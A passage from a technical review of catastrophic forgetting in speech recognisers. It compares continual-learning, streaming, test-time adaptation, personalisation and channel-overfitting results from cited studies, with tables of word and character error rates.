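| Low-rank update that starts in the weakest directions | 46.39 | −39.6 |
| Low-rank update kept out of the strongest 60% | 31.61 | −20.2 |

Without averaging, changing the strongest directions caused eleven times as much forgetting as changing the weakest. This strongly supports the view that the direction of an update matters, and the method finds the directions without using any old speech. Starting a low-rank update in the weak directions had no benefit, because training could move the update out of them. Keeping the update out of the strong directions helped, but much less than the rotation did, possibly because a low-rank update can grow to any size within the directions it is allowed to use.

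Protecting against forgetting reduces accuracy on the new domains. In the first experiment, error was 28.6% on Netherlands Dutch and 20.4% on Flemish, compared with 22.4% and 13.6% for separately fine-tuned models. Error on the dialect was 59.2%, about twice the 29.7% with full fine-tuning. The method has the best average in both experiments, but an operator who needs usable transcripts of dialect speech would do better with a separate model.

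### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what a developer must still have from the old domains, and this often decides the choice before accuracy does.

| Method | Old recordings | Kept between updates, besides the model | Domain label when transcribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, or distillation on stored recordings | A sample of each domain | The sample | No |
| Gated updates | One or more utterances per domain | The utterances | No |
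| EWC | Needed once, to measure importance | One importance value per parameter | No |
| Inverse-Hessian regularisation | Needed once, to measure curvature | Two matrices per layer | No |
| Distillation on new recordings | None | Nothing | No |
| Weight averaging and model editing | None | Nothing | No |
| Low-rank and weakest-direction updates, merged into the model | None | Nothing | No |
| A separate adapter per domain | None | One adapter per domain | Yes, or one run with each adapter |

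Someone who downloads a pretrained model usually has none of its training data, which rules out EWC and inverse-Hessian regularisation in their original form. Public recordings can replace the missing data to some extent. In the June 2026 study, the importance weights for the pretrained languages came from English alone. Adding EWC to low-rank updates cut the final error from 41.8% to 23.9% on English and from 44.5% to 23.9% on Spanish. German improved less, from 88.4% to 60.5%. Wu's French weights also protected other languages, but not English talks. Weight averaging and weakest-direction updates need nothing from the old domains except the old parameters.

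## Forgetting when data arrive as a continuous stream

Most methods that reduce forgetting act when one domain ends and the next begins. A recogniser that learns from its users' audio never receives a signal that the domain has changed. For example, a phone service's calls may come mostly from Scotland in the morning and mostly from India by the evening.

In the strict form of the stream setting, the model trains on each batch once and cannot revisit it, the boundaries between domains are unmarked, and neighbouring batches are alike because they come from the same speaker, region or device.

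Training on each batch only once rules out any method that returns to a finished domain's recordings, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in its original form. Replay still works, but the software has to choose which recordings to store as they arrive. The usual procedure, reservoir sampling, keeps the nth utterance with probability M/n, where M is the number of utterances the store can hold, and overwrites a random stored utterance with it. This gives every utterance so far the same chance of being in the store.

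Without marked boundaries between domains, a developer doesn't know when to average the models, freeze a copy of the old one or start a new adapter. Backward transfer is also harder to measure, because it requires the error on each domain right after the model learned it, and a continuous stream has no such point.

Ordinary training shuffles its recordings, so every batch is a small sample of the whole collection, which helps protect against forgetting. In a stream, neighbouring batches are alike, so hundreds of steps in a row may follow the gradient of one accent or one voice. The model can then forget earlier speakers within an accent as well as earlier accents.

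Many experiments described as "streaming" or "online" meet only some of these conditions. In CGaLore, Vander Eeckt and Van hamme adapted large recognisers to what they call a stream, but each task arrived as a complete data set. When Pekarek Rosin and colleagues trained on MoDiCoL in one pass, all their methods for reducing forgetting used the task boundaries, and only plain fine-tuning ran without them.

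### More talks of the same kind

Yang, Lane and Watanabe (2022), in *Online Continual Learning of End-to-End Speech Recognition Models*, studied a stream with no change of domain. They first trained a recogniser on the 118 hours of speech in the first edition of TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, and it reached a word error rate (WER) of 11.0%. They then split the 334 hours of talks added in the second and third editions into random pieces and trained the model on one piece after another, with ten passes over each. The experiment therefore has no marked boundaries but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

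| Training on the later talks | WER after second edition (%) | WER after third edition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New talks only | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| EWC | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| O-GEM, two pieces | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Retraining from scratch on all talks | 9.0 | 8.1 |

O-GEM (online gradient episodic memory) adapts the gradient projection that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato designed for known tasks. Their version calculates a separate gradient for every old task. O-GEM keeps a single store of old utterances, draws a sample from it and calculates one gradient, g_old. The model then takes its step along

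g = g_new + v · g_old, where v = max(0, −(g_new · g_old) / |g_old|²)

If the gradients don't conflict, v is 0 and the step is unchanged. If they do, v is just large enough to put the step at right angles to g_old. For the earlier example of (1, 3) and (2, −1), v is 0.2. Yang and colleagues drew stored utterances more often if their gradients conflicted with the current update. This gave a lower WER than drawing them at random, for about the same computing time.

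It is unclear whether the model trained only on new talks forgot anything. Strictly defined, forgetting is a rise in error on an earlier domain, and this model's WER fell from 11.0% to 9.8%. But its final WER was still 1.7 points higher than the retrained model's. It may have lost some of what it learned from earlier talks or learned too little from later ones.

Two findings suggest that some of the gap came from forgetting. When the model trained only on new talks, its accuracy on a fixed validation set rose sharply as each piece arrived, then fell during the remaining passes. O-GEM also closed 1.3 of the 1.7 points, although it uses the stored talks only to alter training steps that conflict with them. Separate test sets for each edition's talks would show more directly whether accuracy on the older ones had fallen.

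Cutting the same talks into smaller pieces made O-GEM less accurate.

| Pieces | Hours per piece | Final WER (%) | Update time relative to retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167.0 | 8.5 | 79 |
| 10 | 33.4 | 8.6 | 24 |
| 20 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 13 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 1.9 |

Ten passes over 1.7 hours of speech probably overfit the model to each piece. The savings in the last column are relative to retraining from scratch after every piece, which few operators would do 200 times, so they are less impressive than they look.

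### A stream sorted by accent and speaker

The 2023 accent experiment by Vander Eeckt and Van hamme, which produced the earlier encoder-only results, meets all three conditions. Their 47-million-parameter recogniser first trained on about 350,000 American utterances in Common Voice. It was then updated on a stream of 262,000 utterances in five other accents, sorted by accent and then by speaker. Each batch contained one speaker's recordings, 22 on average, and the model trained on each batch once.

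The table lists the accents in training order, with the WER (%) after training on the whole stream. O-GEM and replay each stored 2,000 utterances.

| Accent | Untouched model | Plain fine-tuning | O-GEM | Replay | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| England | 13.9 | 15.0 | 14.1 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Australian | 15.4 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| Indian | 21.4 | 26.1 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
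| Scottish | 15.2 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 | 14.3 |
| Irish | 11.0 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Average | 15.72 | 17.12 | 16.48 | 15.13 | 15.03 |

Plain fine-tuning left the model worse than the original on five of the six accents. WER on Indian English rose by 4.7 points even though the stream contained Indian recordings. Even on Irish English, the last accent in the stream, the model ended slightly worse than it began. Either training on the earlier accents did damage that the Irish recordings didn't repair, or the model forgot what it had learned from one Irish speaker while training on the next.

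When the accents came in a second order, with Irish and Indian English first, fine-tuning improved results on the last three. Its average was 16.27%, still worse than not updating the model.

O-GEM performed much worse here than on the TED talks. It adjusts the update only when the new gradient conflicts with the gradient on the stored sample, whereas replay trains on stored utterances at every step. This regular training on stored data may matter more when each batch contains a single speaker.

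### Averaging a fast model into a slow one

The last column of the table comes from a method that Vander Eeckt and Van hamme call AOS, for averaging for online continual learning of ASR. It stores no utterances. The software makes two copies of the original model, a fast one that trains on the stream and a slow one that transcribes for users. It then repeats four steps for each batch:

1. The fast model takes one training step on the batch. Nine tenths of its loss is the ordinary loss, and one tenth is distillation from the slow model.
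2. The software calculates a weight, η = F / (F_seen + F). F is the number of audio frames in the batch, and F_seen is the number so far, including the original training data.
3. The slow model moves towards the fast one: θ_slow = (1 − η) · θ_slow + η · θ_fast.
4. The software discards the batch and adds F to F_seen.

For the decoder's parameters, the software counts output word pieces instead of frames.

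The fast model always continues from its own parameters. If it restarted from the slow model's parameters for every batch, the two models would differ by only one training step, and the procedure would be fine-tuning with the learning rate multiplied by η.

With 350,000 original utterances and a batch of 22, the first weight η is only about 0.00006 (counting utterances instead of frames), but the weights add up over nearly 12,000 batches. By the end of the stream, the slow model is 57% the original model (350,000 of 612,000 utterances) and 43% the mean of the fast model's states. The fast model shifts towards each speaker in turn, and averaging its states smooths out those shifts.

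*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* found temporary drops on old tasks even when all the old data was replayed, so it helps to give users the output of a slowly updated copy of the model. In image classification, *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles* (2023) compared a network in training with a running average of its parameters. The average took longer to learn a new task but ended with higher accuracy, and its accuracy on the previous task changed smoothly instead of dropping sharply.

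AOS lowered average WER by only 0.7 points compared with the untouched model, and Indian English didn't improve. In the second order, AOS and replay had the same average WER, 15.11%. The main benefit of AOS is that it didn't worsen recognition on the old domain and didn't require storing anyone's recordings.

AOS also adapts slowly when the original training set is very large. The first release of Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, so 1,000 new hours would move the slow model only about 0.15% of the way. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme multiply F by a factor τ in the formula for η. On the accents, setting τ to 2 for the encoder slightly improved the average, to 14.96%. For Whisper, τ would have to be in the hundreds, far above the values in the experiment, to give 1,000 new hours the influence that the new accents had.

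### Streams without transcripts

Users' audio seldom comes with correct transcripts. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2024), in *Unsupervised Online Continual Learning for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore trained on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own transcripts used as if they were correct. They started with a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks, then streamed 100,000 utterances from TED talks followed by 135,000 from Common Voice in three accents. The table shows WER in per cent at the end of the stream.

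| Training on the stream | LibriSpeech | TED talks | Common Voice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 13.08 |
| Fine-tuning, true transcripts | 8.4 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 12.33 |
| Fine-tuning, pseudo-labels | 7.6 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 12.54 |
| Averaging, true transcripts | 6.7 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.75 |
| Averaging, pseudo-labels | 6.6 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 12.15 |

With fine-tuning, pseudo-labels raised the error on audiobooks by 1.2 points, compared with 2.0 for true transcripts. The model also learned less from pseudo-labels, with WER improving by 1.1 points instead of 1.5 on TED talks and by 1.7 instead of 2.8 on Common Voice.

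Both effects probably have the same cause. The model generates pseudo-labels with its current parameters, so training on them changes it less than training on true transcripts that contradict its predictions. Training on pseudo-labels is close to distillation on new recordings. True transcripts also contain the new domain's wording. Common Voice consists of short sentences with a large and unusual vocabulary, and learning them shifts the model away from the language of novels.

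A second experiment supports the point about wording. When the stream changed the accent and microphone but not the kind of text, pseudo-labels lost almost all of their advantage. WER on the original audiobooks rose from 6.8% to 8.1% with true transcripts and to 7.9% with pseudo-labels.

Results also depend on which part of the model produces the labels. This recogniser has a connectionist temporal classification (CTC) output layer on its encoder as well as a decoder. The pseudo-label rows in the table use labels from the CTC layer alone, which relies on the sound. Labels that also involve the decoder are more accurate on average, but for 1% to 5% of utterances they had little basis in the audio and contained faults such as repeated words. When Vander Eeckt and Van hamme used such labels with their original averaging method, WER on Common Voice finished at 19.5%, worse than with no training.

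The averaging method in the table's last row differs from the original in three ways. The fast model generates the labels because it adapts sooner, distillation is omitted, and each batch passes through the model twice, with different random distortions, before each update. Correcting the CTC output with BERT, a pretrained text model, lowered the average WER further, to 12.01%, close to the 11.88% that replay achieved with true transcripts and 2,000 stored utterances.

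### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation also learns from audio without transcripts, but its goal is to adapt the model to the recording it is transcribing. Researchers measure the model's accuracy on that recording, whereas in continual learning they measure it on all the domains seen so far.

Many of these methods reduce the entropy of the model's output, which measures how undecided the model is:

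H = −Σ p · log p, summed over all possible outputs

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.90, and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11. Lowering the entropy H therefore makes the model more confident in its best guess, which helps when that guess is usually right.

If the software restores the original parameters after each utterance, the model can't forget anything. If it keeps the updated parameters, mistakes can build up. Lin, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech*, compared the two approaches on 10,000 audiobook utterances with added noise. The type of noise changed after every 20 to 500 utterances.

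| Method | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Untouched model | 61.0 |
| Parameters restored after every utterance | 53.3 |
| All changes kept | 100.3 |
| Slow model with temporary copies | 43.2 |
| The same, with automatic resets | 35.8 |

The model became useless when all the changes were kept. A model can have very low entropy without producing correct output, for example by confidently repeating one symbol.

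Lin and colleagues' own method updates a slow model once every five utterances. For each utterance, a temporary copy of the slow model takes several more update steps, transcribes the audio and is then thrown away. Users therefore get the temporary copy's output, whereas in AOS they get the slow model's.

When a stream does not mark where the noise changes, software can detect the changes and reset the model automatically. It compares the loss of a model adapted to the current noise with the loss of the original model on the same audio. When the adapted model's relative advantage shrinks by an unusual amount, the software restores the original parameters. In one run, the noise changed after 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 utterances, and the software reset the model at 510, 1,510 and 2,010. It missed the change at 1,000 but made no unnecessary resets.

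These results give little evidence about forgetting. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause forgetting as the domain changes, and they didn't set out to prevent it. *AcTTA* (2026) criticises test-time adaptation studies in general for usually reporting accuracy only on the new data, while repeated updates gradually overwrite what the model knew. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), E-BATS, a newer speech method, freezes the recogniser and tunes only a few added vectors. Removing those vectors would restore the old model, as switching off an adapter does.

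### Children's speech and helpline calls

Experiments in 2025 trained large pretrained recognisers on stream-like data, but with several passes over each portion. Ahadzi and colleagues studied children's speech because European and American privacy rules require organisations to delete children's recordings once they have served their purpose. To imitate real use, the researchers let half of each batch's new speakers return in the next batch, a quarter in the one after that, and so on.

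Under plain fine-tuning, Whisper Small's error on unseen children rose from 21.42% after the first of the ten batches to 22.27% after the last, with nearly all of the rise by the fourth. EWC prevented this rise. In the TED experiment, by contrast, extra data of the same kind lowered the error. The tests covered only children in grades 3 to 5, so they don't show whether Whisper got worse at transcribing adults.

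Ahadzi and colleagues also tried undoing harmful updates by keeping the last three models, or all of them, and continuing from the one that did best on validation data. This sometimes increased test error. With three saved models and no other protection, it rose from 23.23% to 27.38% at the fifth batch before recovering. The researchers attribute such increases to going back to a model that had not learned from the newest speakers.

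*Navigating the Reality Gap* tests its recogniser on old domains as well as the new one. The recogniser, IndicWav2Vec, is pretrained on Indian languages, and the stream is calls in Hindi to rural health and farming helplines. The plain and EWC runs made three passes over each of 19 segments of 2,000 utterances and updated only low-rank matrices. The table shows WER in per cent.

| Training | Helpline calls | Clean read Hindi | Second general Hindi set |
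|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Stream, no protection | 35.0 | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| Stream, EWC | 34.6 | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Stream, replay | 34.1 | 14.3 | 20.4 |
| All calls together, no protection | 34.9 | 20.3 | 26.4 |

The replay store mixed earlier calls with clean read Hindi. Replay gave the lowest error on the calls and less than half as much forgetting as training on the stream without protection. Replay may have protected clean read Hindi partly because the store and the test used the same collection, but the second general set improved by about as much.

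Training on all the calls together caused more forgetting than training on them as a stream without protection against forgetting, at the same accuracy on calls. Splitting data into successive segments therefore doesn't always make forgetting worse. But the unprotected training run needed correct transcripts, which an understaffed clinic may not have anyone to write.

### Monitoring a stream

A stream has no task boundaries at which to test, so an operator has to test at regular intervals, using a fixed test set for each domain the model already handles. De Lange and colleagues propose a score for this setting called windowed forgetting. For word error rate (WER), it is the largest rise between any test and a later one within a window of w tests. Suppose the WER on an old domain over five tests is 12%, 12%, 19%, 15% and 13%. The first and last scores differ by one point, but windowed forgetting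 with a window of three is seven points. De Lange and colleagues use windows of 10 and 100 tests to catch both sudden drops and slow declines in performance.

Testing a model too rarely during training can miss a complete failure. In one image experiment, testing every 100 training steps missed a fall to zero accuracy on one task in two of five runs. To avoid slowing the training, a second computer can test a snapshot of the model while the original continues to learn.

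A model can't learn from recordings set aside for testing, so De Lange and colleagues checked whether past training examples could be used for testing instead. In an image experiment, the lowest accuracy on old tasks was 0.5% with either kind of data, but windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 80 points on training examples and 65 on held-out ones. Testing on training examples therefore overestimated forgetting, which is safer than underestimating it. Recordings in a replay store are unsuitable for testing because the recogniser may have memorised them.

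When a new region or device appears in the stream, the operator needs a new test set, with human transcripts and speakers who are absent from the training data. A change detector like the one Lin and colleagues built could show when to collect it. The detector responds only to changes in the incoming audio, so it doesn't measure whether the model has become worse at anything.

*Navigating the Reality Gap* tested the model on both general Hindi sets after every segment. Without protection against forgetting, the scores moved erratically from segment to segment, so the measured loss depended partly on when the stream stopped. With replay, the scores changed steadily.

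Error can rise along a stream for reasons other than forgetting, as Huber and Waibel (2024) found in *Continuously Learning New Words in Automatic Speech Recognition* when they taught a recogniser technical terms from 66 computer science lectures. After each lecture they tested it on the same 2.6 hours of TED talks. In one version, they trained small added matrices on pseudo-labelled lecture audio mixed with the original training data. This version learned to recognise over 80% of the occurrences of terms that had appeared often enough, and its WER on the talks stayed close to the original 4.39%.

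Another version left the parameters unchanged and added each lecture's terms to a list the decoder consulted. As the list grew to 2,199 terms, WER on the talks rose by more than 12% (relative) because the recogniser began to output listed words that nobody had said. Emptying the list would restore the original accuracy, so this was not forgetting, though an operator who saw only the rising WER might think it was.

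## Why data from few speakers or one microphone make forgetting worse

Updates often contain far less variety than a model's original training data. A phone may adapt to one owner, and a clinic may record every patient with the same webcam. The argument that such narrow data do more damage than the same hours of varied speech has three premises:

1. The gradient from narrow data mixes a part that all speech shares with a part peculiar to the speaker or the channel. The channel is everything between mouth and file that colours the recording, such as the microphone, its distance, the room, the phone line and compression.
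2. With many speakers, the peculiar parts largely cancel out in the average. With one speaker, they don't.
3. The model can lower its loss by fitting the peculiar part, at the expense of parameter settings that other speakers need.

Studies of speaker and microphone adaptation usually report error rates, not gradients, so the first two premises are supported mainly by arithmetic. The third has more experimental support.

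### Averaging over speakers

Suppose the shared part of the gradient has size 1 and the part specific to each speaker has size 3. If the speaker-specific parts point in unrelated directions, their mean over n speakers has size about 3/√n.

| Speakers | Shared part | Mean of the peculiar parts | Peculiar share of the squared step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 47 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.3 | 8 |

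The last column uses squares because, in the curvature formula, damage to an old domain grows with the square of the distance moved.

The parts of the gradient peculiar to each speaker can also cancel over time. If each batch came from a new speaker, 100 steps would move the parameters 100 units in the shared direction and only about 30 in peculiar directions, because unrelated steps partly cancel. If all 100 batches came from one speaker, the peculiar movement would be 300 units. Actual movement would be smaller because gradients shrink as the model fits the data. The Common Voice stream sorted by speaker falls between these two cases.

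The calculation assumes that peculiar parts are unrelated, but speakers who share an accent, a microphone or a script pull the model partly in the same direction. If the peculiar parts of any two speakers have a correlation of 0.1, their mean over 100 speakers is

3 · √((1 + 99 · 0.1) / 100) ≈ 0.99

instead of 0.3, and no number of extra speakers would bring it below 0.95. A hundred callers on the same phone line can therefore still be narrow data. The shared part may also be much smaller than 1 for a well-trained recogniser, which has already learned most of what all speech has in common.

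An experiment with synthetic voices gives some indirect support for the first premise. Gu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Decoupled Functionally Invariant Path with Synthetic Personal Data for Personalized ASR*, adapted a Mandarin recogniser to a speaker with a Sichuan accent, using ten minutes of real recordings. They then added 100 hours of synthetic speech in either that speaker's voice or someone else's, using the same texts each time so that only the voice differed.

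| Voice of the synthetic speech | Character error rate on the target speaker (%) |
|---|---|
| No synthetic speech | 19.67 |
| The target speaker | 17.89 |
| Two other speakers with Sichuan accents | 18.48 and 19.03 |
| Two speakers with Zhengzhou accents | 19.85 and 19.30 |

The target speaker's own voice helped most, voices with the same accent helped less, and voices from another region hardly helped. This would fit a model that learns some things specific to a speaker and others specific to a region. But the comparison covers only one target speaker, and the differences are all under two points.

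### Personalised models tested on other people

Adapting a recogniser to one person is called personalisation. Many personalisation studies test only that person's speech, so they can't show whether the model has become worse for everyone else.

For *Personalization of End-to-End Speech Recognition on Mobile Devices for Named Entities* (2019), Sim, Beaufays and colleagues asked 100 people to read Wikipedia sentences containing names that were difficult for a Google recogniser. Each person recorded 50 sentences for training, about 4.6 minutes of speech, and 20 for testing. The recogniser was a transducer with 117 million parameters, trained on 27,500 hours of voice searches. For four of the speakers, the researchers also tested the personalised models on other people's voice searches.

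| Parameters updated | Passes over the data | WER on the speaker's sentences (%) | WER on voice searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.2 | 7.3 |
| Text-tracking network only | 15 | 35.9 | 8.3 |
| All | 10 | 35.2 | 10.1 |
| All | 15 | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| All, with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 15 | 28.7 | 9.7 |

Updating only the text-tracking network improved recognition of the speaker about as much as updating all the parameters for ten passes, but it raised error on voice searches by 1.0 point instead of 2.8. The text-tracking network receives no sound, so it can't adapt to the sound of a voice. EWC improved results for both the speaker and voice searches, so some of what the unprotected model had learned didn't help even with the speaker, and probably reflected chance features of the 50 recordings.

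Each speaker also read only about five names, which recurred in the test sentences. Training every parameter on correct transcripts raised the share of spoken names that the model recognised from under 3% to over 70% across all 100 speakers. Precision, the share of names in the output that someone had said at that point, fell from 97.9% to 82.5% because the model had started to write the new names where they didn't belong. The increase in voice-search errors may therefore come from the names as well as the voices.

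Adapting to even less speech, and to speech more like the original training data, did little harm. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Speaker Adaptation Approach for ASR*, trained a recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks and adapted it to four new readers, one at a time, using ten utterances from each. During training, they gradually set the smallest 10% of the encoder's parameters to zero, and adaptation then changed only those parameters. The model also used a fixed set of voice summaries from the training speakers.

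The readers' average WER was 20.5% before adaptation, and the new method reduced it by up to a fifth. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well. Every adapted model became slightly worse on other readers, though usually less so with the new method than with fine-tuning. Five passes over a single utterance lowered error by a relative 6.5%, but the model overfitted much sooner than with ten utterances. Training too long on narrow data can therefore make recognition worse for the target speaker as well.

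### More hours from the same person

Recording one person for longer does not make the data more varied. *Continual Learning for On-Device Speech Recognition using Disentangled Conformers* adapted a LibriSpeech model separately to each of 118 other audiobook readers. Both domains were English audiobooks, so they differed mainly in the reader and perhaps the microphone. The table gives median scores for a 26.6-million-parameter model, except in the last row, which comes from a modified model of similar size.

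| Adaptation to each reader | WER on that reader (%) | WER on the harder LibriSpeech test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| All parameters, 1 hour | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| All parameters, 10 hours | 6.9 | 22.9 |
| All parameters, 10 hours, with distillation | 6.7 | 19.3 |
| Top layer only, 10 hours | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Separate speaker modules, 10 hours | 7.0 | 10.8 |

Training on ten hours of speech from one reader doubled the error on other readers, and training on one hour raised it by about 40%. The ten-hour runs also used three times as many training steps and twice the learning rate, so the extra recordings may not have caused the extra forgetting. Another speech recogniser produced the transcripts for the 118 readers, so a lower error on a reader partly reflects closer agreement with that recogniser.

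The modified model in the last row has a core network for general use and small extra modules for individual speakers. The original training loss covers both the core alone and the core with a random selection of modules, so the core learns to work without them. Adaptation changes some of the modules and leaves the core frozen, so error on LibriSpeech does not change. As with separate adapters, the software has to determine when to switch the modules on.

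Gu and colleagues use a gate, which removes the need for a speaker label. For each of six speakers, they had ten minutes of real recordings for training and twenty for testing. The general test set covers Mandarin and eight of its sub-dialects. The table shows character error rates.

| Adaptation | Target speakers (%) | General test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06 | 12.69 |
| All parameters, real speech | 17.82 | 13.14 |
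| All parameters, real and synthetic speech | 13.79 | 20.81 |
| Adapter, real speech | 14.60 | 20.27 |
| Adapter, real and synthetic speech | 14.57 | 27.47 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 13.46 | 13.16 |

The synthetic speech provided nearly 100 hours of varied sentences in each target speaker's voice. Plain fine-tuning on it greatly improved recognition of that speaker, but error on the general test rose by 8.1 points instead of 0.5. More varied wording evidently didn't make up for the lack of other voices. Synthetic speech can also contain pronunciation errors, which Gu and colleagues suspect harmed the adapter, and a larger data set usually means more training steps.

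Their own method trains in three stages after the original model is ready:

1. An adapter learns from the speaker's real recordings.
2. The adapter learns from the synthetic speech, while distillation keeps its output on the real recordings close to what it was after the first stage.
3. The main network trains on general speech with the adapter in place, while distillation preserves the output on the speaker's recordings.

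When the model transcribes, the gate compares the incoming voice with the target speaker's recordings and adds more of the adapter's output if they are similar. The last stage reduced error on the general test from 20.28% to 13.16%, while error on the target speakers rose only from 13.30% to 13.46%. But this stage needs general speech, so the method includes a form of replay and is hard to run on a phone.

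### Detecting forgetting on a phone

A phone can check for forgetting and stop training when error on general speech rises too far. In *ValSub*, Mehmood, Saravanan and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 utterances for this check. That is about six hours of audio, too much for a phone to store and transcribe repeatedly, so they looked for 100 utterances that would detect the rise nearly as well.

A random 100 utterances are a poor substitute for the full set because the researchers wanted training to stop after a relative rise in WER of only 1%, 1.5% or 2%. The model's WER on the full set was 9.43%. If 100 utterances contain about 1,000 words, the model makes about 94 errors on them, and a 1% rise is about one more error.

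Mehmood and colleagues therefore simulated personalisation in advance, without any real user's data. They grouped other recordings by voice into 72 pseudo-users with 24 utterances each and fine-tuned the model on each one with four training settings. This gave 288 models, each with a forgetting score on the 5,000 utterances. A genetic algorithm then searched for the 100 utterances on which the models' forgetting scores best matched their scores on the full set. It started from 20 random selections. In each of 650 rounds, it kept the ten that matched best, then combined and altered them to make new ones.

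The test used seven real users from a region where the model did badly, with a WER of 46.3%. Each user had 100 short commands for opening apps or calling contacts. Training could last at most 15 passes. The table shows how far the stopping points chosen with the smaller sets were from the one chosen with the full set, averaged over the three limits.

| Set of 100 utterances | Average difference in stopping point (passes) |
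|---|---|
| Chosen by the search | 3.39 |
| First random set | 3.78 |
| Second random set | 6.94 |
| Third random set | 8.65 |
| Random choice among utterances the model first got right | 5.39 |

The search beat the best random set only slightly, and its miss of more than three passes out of 15 was still large. Bigger sets weren't reliably better. At the 1.5% limit, sets of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 utterances missed by 2.21, 3.83, 7.88 and 3.76 passes. The search mainly helps avoid a bad random set, which an operator couldn't recognise without the full 5,000 utterances.

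A small set of utterances can also reveal forgetting only in the kinds of speech it contains. The search selected utterances to match forgetting on the original mixture of telephone, audiobook, distant-microphone and search audio, so they may not show damage to a domain that the mixture barely covers.

### Overfitting to a channel

A model can depend so heavily on one recording channel that it fails on the same speech in another format. Narayanan, Misra and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Domain-Invariant Speech Recognition via Large Scale Training*, trained a model from scratch on 1,000 hours of call-centre audio. Phone audio has 8,000 measurements per second, so it lacks the higher frequencies of ordinary audio, which has 16,000. The model's WER on dictation was 97.8% at 16,000 measurements per second and 24.1% after the researchers reduced the same recordings to 8,000, so the channel alone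 caused the difference.

A model trained on 117,000 hours of varied YouTube videos did better on unfamiliar audio than the call-centre model. Its WER was 16.3% on voice searches, compared with 98.6% for the call-centre model, and 24.2% compared with 27.8% on telephone conversations, which neither model had trained on. The YouTube model also had over 100 times as much data, so variety alone doesn't explain the difference.

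These models started from random parameters, so they had nothing to forget. Their results show that training on data from one channel does not prevent a model from failing on others, which only partly supports the third premise.

### The Thai meeting corpus

*LOTUSDIS* (Tipaksorn, Thatphithakkul and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a Thai version of Whisper large-v3 before and after fine-tuning. The researchers recorded about 20 hours of three-person meetings with nine microphones at once. Condenser and clip-on microphones were 12 to 15 centimetres from each speaker's mouth, and other devices were two, three and ten metres away. The researchers fine-tuned the model on recordings from one type of microphone and tested it on five types. The table shows WER in per cent.

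| Training | Clip-on | Condenser | Device at 2 m | Speakerphone at 3 m | Speakerphone at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.55 | 36.43 | 44.22 | 96.27 | 104.22 |
| Condenser | 22.27 | 19.26 | 27.02 | 97.95 | 113.65 |
| Condenser, with added reverberation | 21.57 | 18.77 | 26.61 | 80.30 | 89.25 |
| Speakerphone at 3 m | 29.38 | 26.61 | 34.51 | 60.17 | 69.86 |
| All five types | 22.77 | 20.40 | 26.42 | 58.15 | 64.04 |

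After training on condenser microphone recordings, the model had a WER of 19.26% on that microphone and 97.95% on the speakerphone three metres away. Tipaksorn and colleagues describe this as a collapse caused by severe overfitting to the device. But the untuned model already had a WER of 96.27% on that speakerphone, so at most 1.7 points of the gap can be due to forgetting. At ten metres, WER rose by 9.4 points after training, which is a clearer loss. WER at that distance exceeds 100%, however, so a change in how much extra text the model outputs could account for much of the rise.

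The model had mostly failed to learn distant speech rather than forgotten it. Training on the condenser microphone also reduced error by about 17 points on the device at two metres, which the model had never been trained on. The training set had 74 speakers, so differences between individual voices should have largely cancelled out. The effect of the microphone remained, but it was not strong enough to make the model fail on every other device.

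Training on recordings from the speakerphone at three metres reduced error on that channel to 60.17%, which shows that a mismatch between training and test channels causes much of the difficulty. The error is still three times that of the condenser microphone. Much of that difference probably comes from the signal, since distant recordings contain more echo and noise and lose high frequencies.

### The Hakka corpus

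Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Role of Audio Channels in ASR Performance Degradation*, argue that signal quality matters more than mismatch. They used recordings of Hakka, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan, made by eight microphones at once, about 183 hours per microphone. They fine-tuned Whisper Small on one microphone at a time and tested each model on all eight. The table shows character error rates for some of the combinations.

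| Training | Condenser (%) | iPhone (%) | Webcam (%) | Average over all eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condenser | 1.64 | 2.32 | 4.40 | 2.50 |
| Clip-on | 1.21 | 1.64 | 3.44 | 1.78 |
| iPhone | 1.29 | 1.63 | 3.19 | 1.76 |
| Webcam | 1.14 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 1.45 |
| All except the webcam | 1.04 | 1.25 | 2.48 | 1.36 |

The webcam had the highest error whichever microphone supplied the training data, and the condenser microphone had the lowest in seven of the eight cases. Huang and colleagues argue that if mismatch between the training and test microphones were the main cause, each model would do best on the microphone it was trained on, and most didn't.

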